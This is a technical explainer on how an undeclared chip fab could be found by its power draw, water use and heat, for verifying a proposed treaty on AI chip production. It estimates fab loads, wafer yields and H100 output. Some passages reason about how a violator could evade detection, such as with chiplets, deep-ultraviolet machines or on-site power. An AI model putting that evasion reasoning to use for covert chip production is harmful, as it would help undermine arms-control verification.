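# Electricity, water and waste heat as signs of a hidden chip factory

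## What does a chip fab consume, and why would anyone search for it that way?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on discs of silicon. It runs day and night, draws from a few to several hundred megawatts of electricity, takes in and discharges a steady flow of water, and releases nearly all of the energy it uses as heat. Governments have had little reason to look for fabs by these traces, because companies announce their fabs and compete for subsidies to build them. That would change if states agreed to limit or monitor the making of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. A state that wanted to cheat could build a fab without reporting it. Guards, cover stories and a plain-looking building would hide a good deal about the fab, but it would still need power and water and have to get rid of its heat. Specialists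 in arms-control verification call such measurable traces signatures.

### Inside the plant

A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across in modern fabs and less than a millimetre thick. Machines, which the industry calls tools, build the chips on it layer by layer. One deposits a thin film, another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist and projects a pattern onto it, and a third etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. Others implant foreign atoms into the silicon, or polish, clean and measure the wafer. An advanced wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times and spends two or three months in the plant. Companies state a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of new wafers that enter production.

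A chip process's generation is called its node and is written in nanometres, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The number once matched a dimension on the chip. It is now closer to a product name, but a smaller number still means denser circuits and usually more steps per wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV printing machines, and each one draws about a megawatt.

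Chips are made in a cleanroom, where the air is filtered and temperature and humidity are tightly controlled, because a particle far too small to see can ruin a chip. This is partly why a fab cannot shut down at night as a furniture factory can. If the fans stop, particles settle, and engineers have to clean and test the room before using it again. Furnaces and vacuum chambers take hours or days to return to stable conditions. Vacuum pumps that cool down may seize on the residues inside them, and any wafer caught in the middle of a step may be scrap. When a winter storm left Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, without power in February 2021, the plant needed several weeks to get back to normal output. The tools are also so expensive that leaving them idle overnight wastes far more money than it saves in electricity. A fab therefore draws about as much power at three in the morning as at three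 in the afternoon, which gives it a high load factor (average draw divided by peak draw).

### Where the electricity and water go

Power arrives at high voltage at a substation, which steps it down for the plant. A large share goes to the tools and their supporting equipment, and very little of that energy ends up in the chips. An EUV machine, for example, fires a laser at tens of thousands of tin droplets a second to make a glowing plasma. It uses roughly a megawatt of electricity to produce a few hundred watts of usable light. The rest becomes heat, and so does the light when something absorbs it.

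Most etching and deposition happens in a vacuum, maintained by pumps on the floor below the cleanroom. Operators generally keep the pumps running even when the chamber is empty, and feed them nitrogen to dilute corrosive and flammable gases. A large fab often gets its nitrogen from an air-separation unit on or beside the site, which is another steady electrical load.

Air handling comes next. Fans recirculate the cleanroom's air through ceiling filters and down past the tools. Because the exhaust system constantly removes fumes along with air, the plant must also draw in outside air, filter it, dry or moisten it, and bring it to the right temperature. The power needed to treat this outside air depends on the weather, which has little effect on most of the plant's load.

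Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, take heat from the air handlers and from the water that cools the tools, and move it into a second water circuit. The electricity that drives the chillers also ends up as heat in that circuit. Suppose a plant draws 50 MW in all, and 35 MW of heat reaches the chilled water. If the chillers move five units of heat for each unit of electricity, they use 7 MW and pass on 42 MW. The remaining 8 MW leaves with exhaust air and wastewater and through the walls and roof. These figures are illustrative, but in any steadily running plant the heat leaving must equal the total power drawn.

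A fab has its own plant for making ultrapure water, because wafers need rinsing after almost every chemical step and tap water would leave more dirt on them than it removed. The plant pushes water through membranes, strips out dissolved gases and the remaining ions, and kills bacteria with ultraviolet light. It then keeps the purified water circulating, because bacteria grow in still water. The membranes reject some of the intake as salty water, which many fabs reuse where the salt is tolerable.

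The scrubbers are one such place. They wash acid and alkaline gases out of the exhaust with water sprays before the air leaves through roof stacks. Smaller units near the tools burn off gases that are too dangerous, or too potent as greenhouse gases, to release. These units often burn natural gas, so a fab usually uses some fuel as well as electricity.

The heat from the chillers goes to the cooling towers, where warm water trickles down through a draught of air. Part of the water evaporates, and the rest returns cooler. Operators add fresh make-up water to replace the vapour and drain some of the circulating water before its salts become too concentrated. Finally, the plant treats its rinse water, which carries acids, ammonia, metals and fluoride. It neutralises or precipitates these before discharging the water to a sewer or river.

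The electricity a plant uses determines how much heat it gives off, so the operator can reduce the heat only by running fewer tools or more efficient ones. The operator can still choose where the heat leaves the site and how thinly to spread it.

### Why an undeclared fab would matter

The most detailed plan for an agreement of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is a model treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with extreme risks from AI, and no government has adopted it. It would cap the computation used to train an AI system and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s together outside a monitored site. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that serves as a common unit of AI computing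 power.) Inspectors can only check those rules if they know where the chips are.

Under Article VI, a technical body would monitor fabrication, memory production, testing, packaging and assembly so that it could track every new AI chip until its installation in a declared facility. Production would halt at any plant where tracking was not feasible. The article also aims to ensure that "unmonitored supply chains are not established", and an undeclared fab would defeat that aim.

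Even a fab that is tiny by commercial standards could matter a great deal. The H100's main die measures about 814 mm², so a 300 mm wafer has room for about sixty. If half of them work, one wafer yields thirty chips, nearly twice the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. A hidden line that started only 100 wafers a month would produce about 36,000 chips a year. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a year's output would fill four sites just below this size. This estimate somewhat overstates what a violator could produce, because finished AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which the violator would have to make, hoard or divert, and chips from an older node would each do less work.

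### What the proposals offer for finding one

Most of the published measures concern known fabs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a registry of key production sites, custody records for components moving through the supply chain, and inspectors and cameras inside the fabs. They consider this manageable because fewer than twenty facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly suggests that verifiers could work through the few companies that fabricate advanced chips, since those companies can see the designs they manufacture. Neither measure covers a fab that verifiers don't know about.

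To find unregistered plants, Scher and Thiergart turn to national intelligence agencies, which would use satellites, human sources and other information to spot them being built or run. They rate this as highly feasible within a year, though they say they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They also say that a covert chip supply chain looks very difficult to build and that whistleblower programmes may be enough to expose one. Their entry on visual satellite images mentions fabs under construction, but their entries on infrared images and power grid analysis are about data centres.

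In the summary of *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that remote sensing could detect both unauthorised data centres and semiconductor manufacturing by "visual and thermal signatures". The discussion that follows covers only data centres, as does their section on energy monitoring. In that section, a state obtains grid data by espionage, or measures grid activity with its own devices, and uses a site's energy use to estimate its computation. The equivalent for a fab would be to estimate wafer starts from power use, which they do not attempt.

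*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also includes finding undeclared sites, in this case clusters of AI chips, as one of the goals of a verification regime. It relies mainly on technical checks of the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, and classes satellite images among the less robust supplements.

Baker's earlier paper, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), does connect power measurement with chipmaking. It suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines, or on their power systems, to monitor production levels. These instruments would be inside declared fabs, where they might reveal output that the owner had not reported. Baker distinguishes unreported output from undeclared machines inside a declared fab, and from production at a wholly undeclared one, which he describes as a theoretical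 possibility.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows the same pattern in its comparison of eight proposals. Six include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of power consumption, but the paper lists both as ways to find existing chips. For controlling new chips, it lists production tracking, export controls and fab inspections (which appear in three proposals), but no way to search for a fab. None of the works in this group makes a full case for finding a hidden fab by its power draw or heat, though one summary asserts in a single line that heat could reveal one.

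Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. They add that covert fabs will become feasible if the computing power needed for a violation keeps falling, but would still be larger than the hidden data centres that inspectors would have to find at the same threshold. It is reasonable to put data centres first, but they support the claim about size without estimating how small a useful fab could be. Equipment is the main obstacle to a covert fab, but it is less of an obstacle at older nodes. Deep-ultraviolet machines, which are far more common than EUV machines, can print 7 nm chips with repeated exposures, and China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has made chips that way. Scher and colleagues also note that China has an emerging domestic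 supply chain.

If a state can make or stockpile its own chipmaking tools, export records will not reveal its fab. Inspectors could still look for the fab's power use, water use and waste heat, even if procurement tracking failed completely. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because a state could split its computing among many small sites. A fab is harder to split up because each site would need nearly the full range of tools. Scher and Thiergart's approach also assumes that inspectors know where every chip is made.

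### Noticing a load and recognising a fab

Searching for a hidden fab by its electricity use, water use and waste heat involves two tasks. The first is to find a site with a large load, such as one that draws 50 MW, evaporates large amounts of water, or stays warmer than its surroundings all winter. The second is to recognise the site as a fab.

High electricity use helps a searcher find large facilities but does little to show which of them is a fab. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a utility can see a data centre's constant 10 MW load, but that it blends in with the loads of cryptocurrency mines, large hospitals and continuous industrial customers such as smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and fabs. Someone searching for a fab would have to distinguish it from these other customers and from data centres too. By one estimate they cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed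 10 MW, and that is probably an undercount.

Suppose a country has 1,000 steady electrical loads above some size, one of which is a hidden fab, and analysts have a test that detects a fab 90% of the time but wrongly flags 5% of other plants. The test will flag about 50 other sites and probably the fab, so each flagged site has roughly a 2% chance of being the fab. A test that better distinguishes fabs from other plants would help, as would a register that accounts for most of the 1,000 loads before testing.

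Inspectors can easily recognize a chip fab once they are inside. Wasil and colleagues point out that the presence of EUV machines would show what kinds of chip a plant can make, and that the floor area and the number of lithography machines would limit how much it could produce. A signature detected from a distance therefore only has to be good enough to justify sending inspectors, provided that the agreement allows inspections on suspicion and that the list of suspected sites is short enough to visit.

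Noticing a load and recognising it as a chip fab can also fail for different reasons. A load may go unnoticed because it is small compared with others nearby, or because the plant generates its own power and never appears in a utility's records. Recognition fails when the plant resembles something ordinary, and no test of this kind would expose a fab that openly makes car chips and also makes AI chips on the side.

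All the worked examples use three hypothetical plants of fixed size, called the reference fabs, so that we can judge these failures with numbers. The comparison with homes scales up Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 5,500 American households for 6 MW.

| Reference fab | Average load | Electricity in a year | US homes with the same use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 MW | 44 GWh | about 4,600 |
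| Medium | 50 MW | 440 GWh | about 46,000 |
| Large | 200 MW | 1,750 GWh | about 183,000 |

A small fab is hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart consider a 6 MW data centre probably too small to be detected by its power use. Koopmanschap and Barten report that cooling towers and large water-cooled chiller plants pay for themselves only above 5 to 10 MW. A 5 MW fab might therefore use air-cooled chillers, the long metal boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets, and it would then evaporate no water to remove its heat.

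## How much electricity does a fab draw, and how little could a hidden one draw?

The reference fabs draw 5, 50 and 200 MW. The upper end is well documented, because utilities plan for large fabs and their owners publish energy figures. There are no published loads for small secret fabs, so the lower end is calculated from assumptions about the minimum a working line needs.

### What large fabs draw

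Wen-sheng Tseng, chair of Taiwan's state-owned utility Taipower, said each fab needs around 200 MW, according to the March 2026 Tom's Hardware news story *Taiwan expects power demand to increase by more than 5GW by 2030*. Fabs planned or under construction on the island will need 5.3 to 5.4 GW in total, according to the story, or about 27 fabs of that size. A utility plans for a customer's peak demand plus some margin, so these fabs probably draw a little less than 200 MW on average.

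A better average comes from Arizona, where the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, is building three fabs on one site. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had to assess the project's environmental effects before the US government could subsidise it. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024) estimates that each fab will use 2.85 GWh a day in full production, an average of about 119 MW. The estimate is based on observations at Fab 18, the working plant in Tainan that TSMC is copying, but it is still rough. NIST assigns all three fabs the same electricity use, although it expects each to need a fifth more water than the one before. The first fab makes 4 and 5 nm chips and the others will make 3 nm, 2 nm or newer ones, so the newer fabs probably draw more than 119 MW. Each fab would also burn 14,160 therms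 of natural gas a day, which adds about 17 MW of heat.

The largest figure is for four fabs that Micron, an American memory-chip maker, plans to build at Clay in New York State. Coin and Knauss, in *Micron's unmatched environmental impact at Clay chip fabs doubles in latest estimates*, reported in August 2023 that the finished complex would use 16 billion kWh a year, more than the 11 billion kWh that all of Micron's existing fabs used together. The complex would draw an average of 1.8 GW, or nearly 460 MW per fab. The estimate had doubled in less than a year, and local officials described it as a worst case that would let them reserve capacity. I would treat the per-fab figure as a ceiling for a very large memory fab, not a typical load.

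The electricity figures vary partly because people use "fab" to mean different things. NIST counts one production building and its share of the supporting plant. TSMC's Fab 18 is a group of such buildings, which the company calls phases, and Micron's four buildings would be unusually large, at 1.2 million square feet each. Someone searching for a campus like Fab 18 would be looking for several loads of the size NIST describes.

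Units cause larger errors than definitions do. A gigawatt is a rate of use, and a gigawatt-hour is the energy that a one-gigawatt load uses in an hour. *EUV Lithography*, by the semiconductor research firm TechInsights, forecasts that leading-edge fabs could use more than 54,000 GWh a year by 2030, an average load of about 6.2 GW. Some popular reports have printed this as 54,000 gigawatts, which is several times the capacity of all the world's power stations. Taipei Times (2025) made the opposite error, giving TSMC's domestic electricity use in 2023 as "205 kilowatt-hours", less than many refrigerators use in a year. The cost figures in the same story imply about 20 billion kWh, so the translation probably dropped the Chinese unit for a hundred million.

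### From megawatts to wafers

The energy needed per wafer links a fab's output to its load:

average load in MW = wafer starts per month × kWh per wafer ÷ 730,000

One megawatt drawn steadily for an average month of 730 hours is 730,000 kWh. At a rounded 1,500 kWh per wafer, the small reference fab would start about 2,400 wafers a month, the medium one 24,000 and the large one 97,000.

The energy per wafer depends on the node. Greenpeace's *Appendix A. Methodology*, which Alex de Vries wrote for a study of AI chip production, lists figures from a modelling paper by Garcia Bardon and colleagues. The paper adds up the electricity used in every step of a complete process, including the cooling, vacuum pumps and other equipment that supports the tools. The table below multiplies its figures per square centimetre by the 707 cm² of a 300 mm wafer and applies the formula.

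| Node | Modelled kWh per wafer | Wafer starts per month at 5 MW | At 50 MW | At 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 670 | 5,500 | 55,000 | 219,000 |
| 14 nm | 800 | 4,600 | 46,000 | 182,000 |
| 7 nm (with EUV) | 1,480 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 98,000 |
| 5 nm | 2,030 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 72,000 |
| 3 nm | 2,310 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 63,000 |

A 3 nm wafer takes about three and a half times as much electricity as a 28 nm wafer, mainly because it goes through many more steps. imec (2025), a Belgian chip research centre, reports that energy per wafer is still rising with each node.

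Real plants seem to use more electricity than the model predicts. According to TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report*, the company used 30,990 GWh of energy that year, about 93% of it purchased electricity, for an average electrical load of 3.3 GW. Stock Analysis' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (TSM)* (2026), a data aggregator's page, lists 15.02 million wafers shipped, with smaller wafers converted to 300 mm equivalents by area. Dividing the purchased electricity by that number gives about 1,900 kWh per wafer. Dividing it by TSMC's stated annual capacity of over 17 million wafers gives about 1,700. These averages cover a mix of nodes, many of them old, so they should be well below the model's 5 nm figure, but they nearly reach it. However, the company total also includes research, chip packaging and new fabs that are still starting up, which a small single-purpose plant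 would partly avoid.

Two checks on the newest nodes give similar results. TSMC reports using 34.7 kWh per mask layer (each pattern printed on a wafer), and a 5 nm wafer has roughly 80 layers. That makes about 2,800 kWh per wafer, if a 5 nm layer takes no more energy than the company's average layer. In 2022, TSMC planned for its first two Arizona fabs to make over 600,000 wafers a year in total. At NIST's daily rate, the two fabs would use 2,080 GWh a year, or up to 3,500 kWh per wafer. A fair range for a 5 nm wafer is therefore 2,000 to 3,500 kWh.

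*Semiconductor Emission Explorer* (Semenova, 2025) gathers the reports of 28 chipmakers that held 68% of the world's capacity in 2023. Together they used 131,278 GWh. Semenova gives world capacity as 29.6 million wafers a month in 200 mm equivalents, so these companies could make about 107 million 300 mm wafers a year, which works out to 1,220 kWh per wafer of capacity. If they filled 80% of that capacity, an assumption for a year of weak demand, they used about 1,500 kWh per wafer made. The round number above is a reasonable industry average, but it is too low for a modern AI chip.

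### Tools, buildings and EUV machines

Fans, chillers and other supporting systems use more than half of a fab's electricity. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reduces peak power consumption of EUV tools by 44%* (2025) gives the company's 2024 split as 46.1% for fab tools and 53.9% for supporting systems. For every kilowatt the tools draw, the rest of the site therefore draws nearly 1.2 kW.

An EUV machine draws more power than any other tool in a fab. According to TechInsights, each one uses up to 10.2 GWh a year, an average of about 1.2 MW. That is roughly what 1,100 American homes use. The newest type, which prints finer patterns through larger optics, reportedly draws about 1.4 MW.

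The same firm estimates that a fab's EUV machines together use only about 11% of its electricity. At that share, the medium reference fab could run about five machines and the large one about nineteen. For the small 5 MW fab, 11% is 0.55 MW, less than half of what one machine draws. A single machine would use nearly a quarter of that fab's power, which any commercial engineer would find odd.

Owners can trim these loads somewhat. TSMC says its energy-saving programme cut the machines' peak draw by 44% without reducing output. The programme saves much less energy over a year, up to 8% of what a machine uses, so the change would barely show in monthly electricity totals.

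### What 5 MW means in AI chips

De Vries's figures refine the rough count of thirty H100s per wafer. They put the chip's main die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) at 25.59 by 32.16 mm, and 57 of these fit on a wafer. To estimate how many work, engineers often use Murphy's yield model, in which A is the die's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre:

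yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) ÷ AD)²

With a die area of 8.23 cm² and 0.1 defects per cm², the density reported for TSMC's 5 nm process, the yield is 46.4%. That leaves 26.4 good dies per wafer, or about 26.2 finished GPUs if 1% fail in packaging. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) uses the same model and defect density but counts only the part of the die where a defect would do harm, which raises the yield. Nvidia also sells H100s with some computing blocks switched off, so a flawed die can often still be sold. De Vries's figure is therefore more likely too low than too high for a mature process.

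De Vries estimates that making the GPU dies for all 600,000 H100s shipped in 2023 took 22,915 wafers and 46.5 GWh, an average load of 5.3 MW. On the modelled figures, a fab the size of the small reference fab could have made all of those dies.

Making an H100's memory takes more electricity than making its GPU. Each H100 has five stacks of eight memory dies, and each stack sits on a base die. At an 80% yield, the 600,000 units needed 63,662 memory wafers and 7,958 base-die wafers, or about three wafers for every GPU wafer. Each of these wafers takes less energy to make than a GPU wafer, because memory makers use 10 nm-class processes, but together they took about 74 GWh. Logic and memory production together draw 13.8 MW and use 201 kWh per H100. De Vries had no separate measurement for memory, so he used the energy figures for logic at a similar node.

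The next table converts this into output for the three reference fabs. The higher number in each range uses the modelled energy per wafer, and the lower one scales that energy up to the 3,500 kWh implied by the Arizona figures.

| Reference fab | H100-class GPUs a year if the fab makes only the GPU dies | If the same electricity must also cover the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 330,000 to 560,000 | 130,000 to 220,000 |
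| Medium, 50 MW | 3.3 to 5.6 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Large, 200 MW | 13 to 23 million | 5 to 9 million |

De Vries lists about four million flagship Nvidia and AMD accelerators for 2024, and making their wafers, including those for memory, took 984 GWh of electricity. That is an average load of 112 MW for nearly all the AI GPUs sold worldwide that year, though the list leaves out in-house chips such as Google's.

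These numbers leave out the silicon interposer, a thin slab that carries the GPU and its memory side by side. One wafer holds only nine H100 packages, so 600,000 units need about 67,000 interposer wafers, three times as many wafers as the GPUs need. An interposer has wiring but no transistors, so its wafer should take well under the 670 kWh of a 28 nm one. Even at 670 kWh each, the interposer wafers would add 45 GWh. On the modelled figures, a violator who made everything domestically would still draw less than 20 MW to produce 600,000 units a year.

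A hidden fab would probably have worse yields than TSMC. At 0.5 defects per cm², the same formula gives a yield of 5.7%, which leaves three good H100 dies per wafer and cuts the small fab's output to between 40,000 and 70,000 a year. The violator could get around this by making smaller dies and joining them in the package, as AMD does with its MI300X. De Vries estimates that AMD's compute dies measure 10.5 by 11.5 mm, with 477 to a wafer. At 0.5 defects per cm², 56% of those would work, giving about 320 cm² of good silicon per wafer, compared with about 220 cm² from a line making H100 dies at 0.1 defects per cm². Having more parts makes packaging harder, though. If every part has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, as *Embodied Emissions* assumes, a package of twenty parts comes out whole about 82% of the time.

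The chips use far more electricity than the fab that makes them. Making an H100, including its memory, takes at most as much electricity as running it at its full 700 W for two to three weeks. If the small fab made 330,000 GPUs in a year, running them all at full power would take about 230 MW, not counting servers and cooling. A search based on electricity use is therefore much more likely to find where the chips are installed than where they were made, unless their owner spreads them across many sites or keeps them in storage.

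### Does the formula hold for a very small fab?

The formula underestimates power at low output. For 100 wafers a month at 5 nm, it gives 0.28 MW with the modelled energy and 0.48 MW at 3,500 kWh per wafer, which a supermarket could draw. But a line that prints with EUV needs at least one EUV machine, which uses about 850,000 kWh a month. At this output, that is 8,500 kWh per wafer, four times the modelled energy for the entire process. One machine could probably handle a few thousand 5 nm wafers a month, so it would be idle nearly all the time, but an idle machine still draws part of its normal power.

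The rest of the plant is also hard to scale down. Even a fab that makes few wafers needs every kind of tool in its process. The power drawn by cleanroom fans, exhaust, outside-air treatment and the ultrapure water loop depends on the size of the room and the number of tools, and hardly changes with the number of wafers.

TSMC's figures show that a chipmaker's power use follows its output only weakly. Between 2022 and 2023, when the chip industry was in a downturn, TSMC's energy use per mask layer rose from 27.7 to 40.5 kWh while its total energy use rose by 10%, so it must have printed about a quarter fewer layers. New 3 nm lines that were not yet full explain some of the increase, but they show the same effect, because a line already draws much of its full power while it is starting up. The 3 nm process made 1.5 times as much product per kilowatt-hour in its second year of volume production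 as in its first.

The scrubbers that burn off gases near the tools show the effect on a smaller scale. TSMC used to keep backup scrubbers at 700 to 1,000 °C while the primary ones were working, so that the backups could take over at once. Putting 2,444 backup units into a sleep mode saved 85 GWh a year, an average of about 4 kW per unit.

To estimate the lowest fixed load, suppose a complete line needs 100 tools, one or two of each important kind, and each draws 25 kW on average, idle time included. The tools would then draw 2.5 MW, and at TSMC's split between tools and supporting systems, the whole site would draw 5.4 MW. If each tool drew half as much, the total would be 2.7 MW. An EUV machine would add 1.2 MW, plus perhaps 0.2 MW to remove its heat. The tool count and the draw per tool are both guesses, and a builder who accepted a cramped room and frequent stoppages might need less power.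 Still, an advanced 300 mm line would be hard to run on much less than 2 or 3 MW, and the small reference fab looks close to the size of a line with little more than one of each tool.

A more realistic formula for a small fab adds a constant:

average load in MW = fixed load + wafer starts per month × extra kWh per wafer ÷ 730,000

With a fixed load of 4 MW and 700 extra kWh per wafer, a line that starts 100 wafers a month draws 4.1 MW, and one that starts 1,500 draws 5.4 MW. At the yields above, the smaller line could make 31,000 GPUs a year and the larger one 470,000. An analyst who measured 5 MW could not tell which line it was. In this range, an analyst can use the load to infer that a line exists and to set a rough upper limit on its output.

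A violator who wants only a few thousand chips cannot shrink the load to match, which helps the searcher. Running the line in bursts would not help the violator much, because each restart would take weeks. Efficiency measures would not cut the load much either. TSMC carried out 2,141 energy-saving measures in 2025 and saved about 900 GWh, roughly 3% of its electricity. Its cumulative saving from 2016 to 2025 was 16%. A covert operator with fewer engineers and older tools is unlikely to beat that by much, so it would have to hide the source of its power instead, for instance by generating it on site.

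### A fab without EUV

The most likely builder of a secret fab is a violator that cannot get EUV machines or would draw attention by moving them. It would have to use deep-ultraviolet machines, which each draw roughly a tenth as much power as an EUV machine. These machines can make large AI chips, as TSMC showed by using them to make Nvidia's A100, which has an 826 mm² die, on a 7 nm process.

Dropping EUV lowers the fixed load by a megawatt or so, but it doesn't reduce the electricity needed to process each wafer. Deep ultraviolet may need two to four exposures to print a fine layer that EUV prints in one, with extra deposition and etching between them. Those steps use power, and a 7 nm wafer made this way has a larger carbon footprint than one made with EUV. The 1,480 kWh in the table is for a process with EUV, so it is best treated as a lower bound here.

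The chips are also weaker. An A100 does about a third as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H100, and the same number of dies fit on a wafer. The small fab would make the equivalent of 145,000 to 245,000 H100s a year if it matched TSMC's defect density and drew 1,480 to 2,500 kWh per wafer. With 0.5 defects per cm² and large dies, it would make the equivalent of 18,000 to 30,000. Even 18,000 is more than the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre.

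## How much water does a fab take in, evaporate and discharge?

A large fab usually gets rid of most of its heat by evaporating water. Rinsing the wafers takes even more water, but most of that leaves through a drain. Rinse water is easier to hide because the operator can reuse it, which isn't possible with the vapour.

American documents give these flows in millions of gallons a day (MGD). One MGD is about 3,785 cubic metres a day.

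### A day's water in the medium fab

The medium reference fab draws 50 MW and, at 1,500 kWh per wafer, starts about 800 wafers a day. In the following water balance, the cooling figures come from the plant's heat. The other inputs are round assumptions, which the real sites below help to check.

Popular accounts often say a 300 mm wafer needs 1,500 gallons (5,700 litres) of ultrapure water. That figure seems to date from older, simpler processes, but as a starting point it gives about 4,500 m³ a day. The membranes that purify the water typically pass three quarters of what enters them and reject the rest with the salts, so the purification plant takes in 6,000 m³ a day and rejects 1,500 m³.

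Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.45 MJ, so each megawatt that leaves as vapour uses up 35 m³ of water a day:

evaporation in m³ per day = heat in MW × 86,400 ÷ 2,450

In the earlier example of a 50 MW plant, 42 MW reached the cooling towers. A tower gets rid of perhaps a fifth of its heat by warming the air and the rest by evaporation, so about 34 MW goes into evaporating 1,200 m³ of water a day. If the operator lets the salts build up to five times their original concentration, it must drain a fifth of the make-up water, equal to a quarter of the evaporation, or 300 m³ a day. The towers therefore need 1,500 m³ of make-up water a day.

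Suppose the scrubbers take another 500 m³ and lose 100 m³ of it as vapour. With no reuse, the fab takes in 8,000 m³ a day, evaporates 1,300 m³ and discharges 6,700 m³.

No modern fab would waste that much. The membrane reject can go to the scrubbers and cooling towers, and water from the last rinses in each cleaning step is purer than tap water, so the operator can send it back to the purification plant. The table shows the effect of reusing all the reject and half the rinse water, and then of also recycling 95% of the remaining wastewater. It leaves out the extra draining that saltier make-up water would require.

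| 50 MW fab, m³ a day | No reuse | Reject and half the rinse water reused | 95% of remaining wastewater recycled as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 8,000 | 4,250 | 1,450 |
| Evaporated | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Discharged | 6,700 | 2,950 | 150 |

Recycling cuts the discharge by a factor of about 45 but does not reduce evaporation. As long as the plant uses cooling towers, its heat output determines its minimum water intake.

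### Phoenix and Clay

NIST expects TSMC's three Phoenix fabs to need 4.75, 5.70 and 6.84 million gallons a day (MGD), or 17.29 MGD together (about 65,000 m³ a day), and to discharge 13.83 MGD. Each fab's discharge is 80% of its intake. A 2021 county estimate for a hypothetical chip plant in New York, in a report carried by the New York Rural Water Association, has the same ratio, with 5 MGD going in and 4 MGD coming out. The planners probably used a rule of thumb, so these numbers are weaker evidence than they look.

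The fab's heat output provides an independent check on the water figures. The first Phoenix fab would release about 136 MW of heat, including heat from its natural gas. Its intake exceeds its discharge by 0.95 MGD (3,600 m³ a day), and evaporating that much water would carry off 102 MW, or three quarters of the heat. That share is quite believable, particularly in a desert.

The city will probably supply much less than 17 MGD. Axios' *TSMC building water reclamation plant for Phoenix facilities* cites a projection that the three fabs will use 16.4 MGD but need only about 4.2 MGD from the city, because TSMC will recycle the rest. NIST's figures give nearly the same result. If TSMC recycled 95% of the 13.83 MGD of wastewater, the city would supply 4.15 MGD, of which 3.46 MGD would evaporate. Three fabs releasing 136 MW each could evaporate at most 3.8 MGD, so the city's share is already close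 to the amount needed to remove the heat.

A fab's published water demand can differ from the amount a meter would record. NIST lists the first fab's 4.75 MGD as demand on the city. TSMC told Axios that the fab uses about 4.75 MGD and that 65% of this is recycled, which would leave the city supplying about 1.7 MGD.

Micron's four planned memory fabs at Clay would use far more. In 2023 the company raised its estimate of the finished site's intake from about 20 MGD to 48 MGD, the public radio station WRVO reported in *Micron estimates needing up to 48 million gallons of water a day*. WRVO's *What does Micron's estimated 48 million gallons of water per day mean?* (2023) put the city of Syracuse's use at about 40 MGD. WRVO had reported that summer that the site could produce up to 20 MGD of wastewater (WRVO, 2023).

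Those two figures can't both describe the finished plant. They would leave 28 MGD to evaporate, which takes 3 GW of heat, but the site would draw only about 1.8 GW. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) gives the same 48 MGD intake but lists 33.5 MGD of industrial wastewater and 2.6 MGD of sewage. Evaporating the remaining 11.9 MGD would carry off about 1.3 GW of heat, which is consistent with the site's power draw.

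Inspectors could run the same check on any declared plant. The difference between its water meter and its sewer meter gives a rough lower limit on the heat it gives off, even if the plant generates its own electricity. However, they would have to count every pipe that carries water in or out. For example, the Commerce Department expects Micron's first fab to take in 7.85 MGD of fresh water and discharge 8.7 MGD. The discharge is larger because the fab would also use some reclaimed municipal water, which the intake figure leaves out.

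### Litres per wafer, and what that looks like from outside

NIST's water figures for TSMC's first two Phoenix fabs come to as much as 24,000 litres per wafer at planned output, about three times the 8,300 litres (2,200 gallons) in popular accounts. Leading-edge wafers go through many more cleaning steps, and the planners may also have left some margin. Recycling 95% of the wastewater would cut the intake to about 5,800 litres per wafer, nearly all of which would evaporate.

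Water per kilowatt-hour varies less than water per wafer. Before large-scale recycling, the first Phoenix fab would take in 6.3 litres for each kWh it uses. Micron's first fab would take in 3.3 litres of fresh water, and the full Clay site 4.2. The next table applies this range to the reference fabs. Its evaporation column assumes evaporation removes all the heat, which overstates a real plant's evaporation by perhaps a third. The comparison with homes uses the Commerce Department draft's figure of 400 gallons per household per day. The farmland column assumes a crop that needs 600 mm of irrigation a year.

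| Reference fab | Intake with modest reuse, m³ a day | Evaporation at most, m³ a day | US homes using as much as evaporates | Irrigated land using as much as evaporates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 MW | 400 to 760 | 180 | 120 | 11 hectares |
| Medium, 50 MW | 4,000 to 7,600 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 110 hectares |
| Large, 200 MW | 16,000 to 30,000 | 7,100 | 4,700 | 430 hectares |

A large fab evaporates about as much water as the homes in a town of 12,000 people use. That is less remarkable in farming country, where eight circular fields watered by rotating sprinkler arms use about as much. The small fab evaporates about a fifth of what one such field uses.

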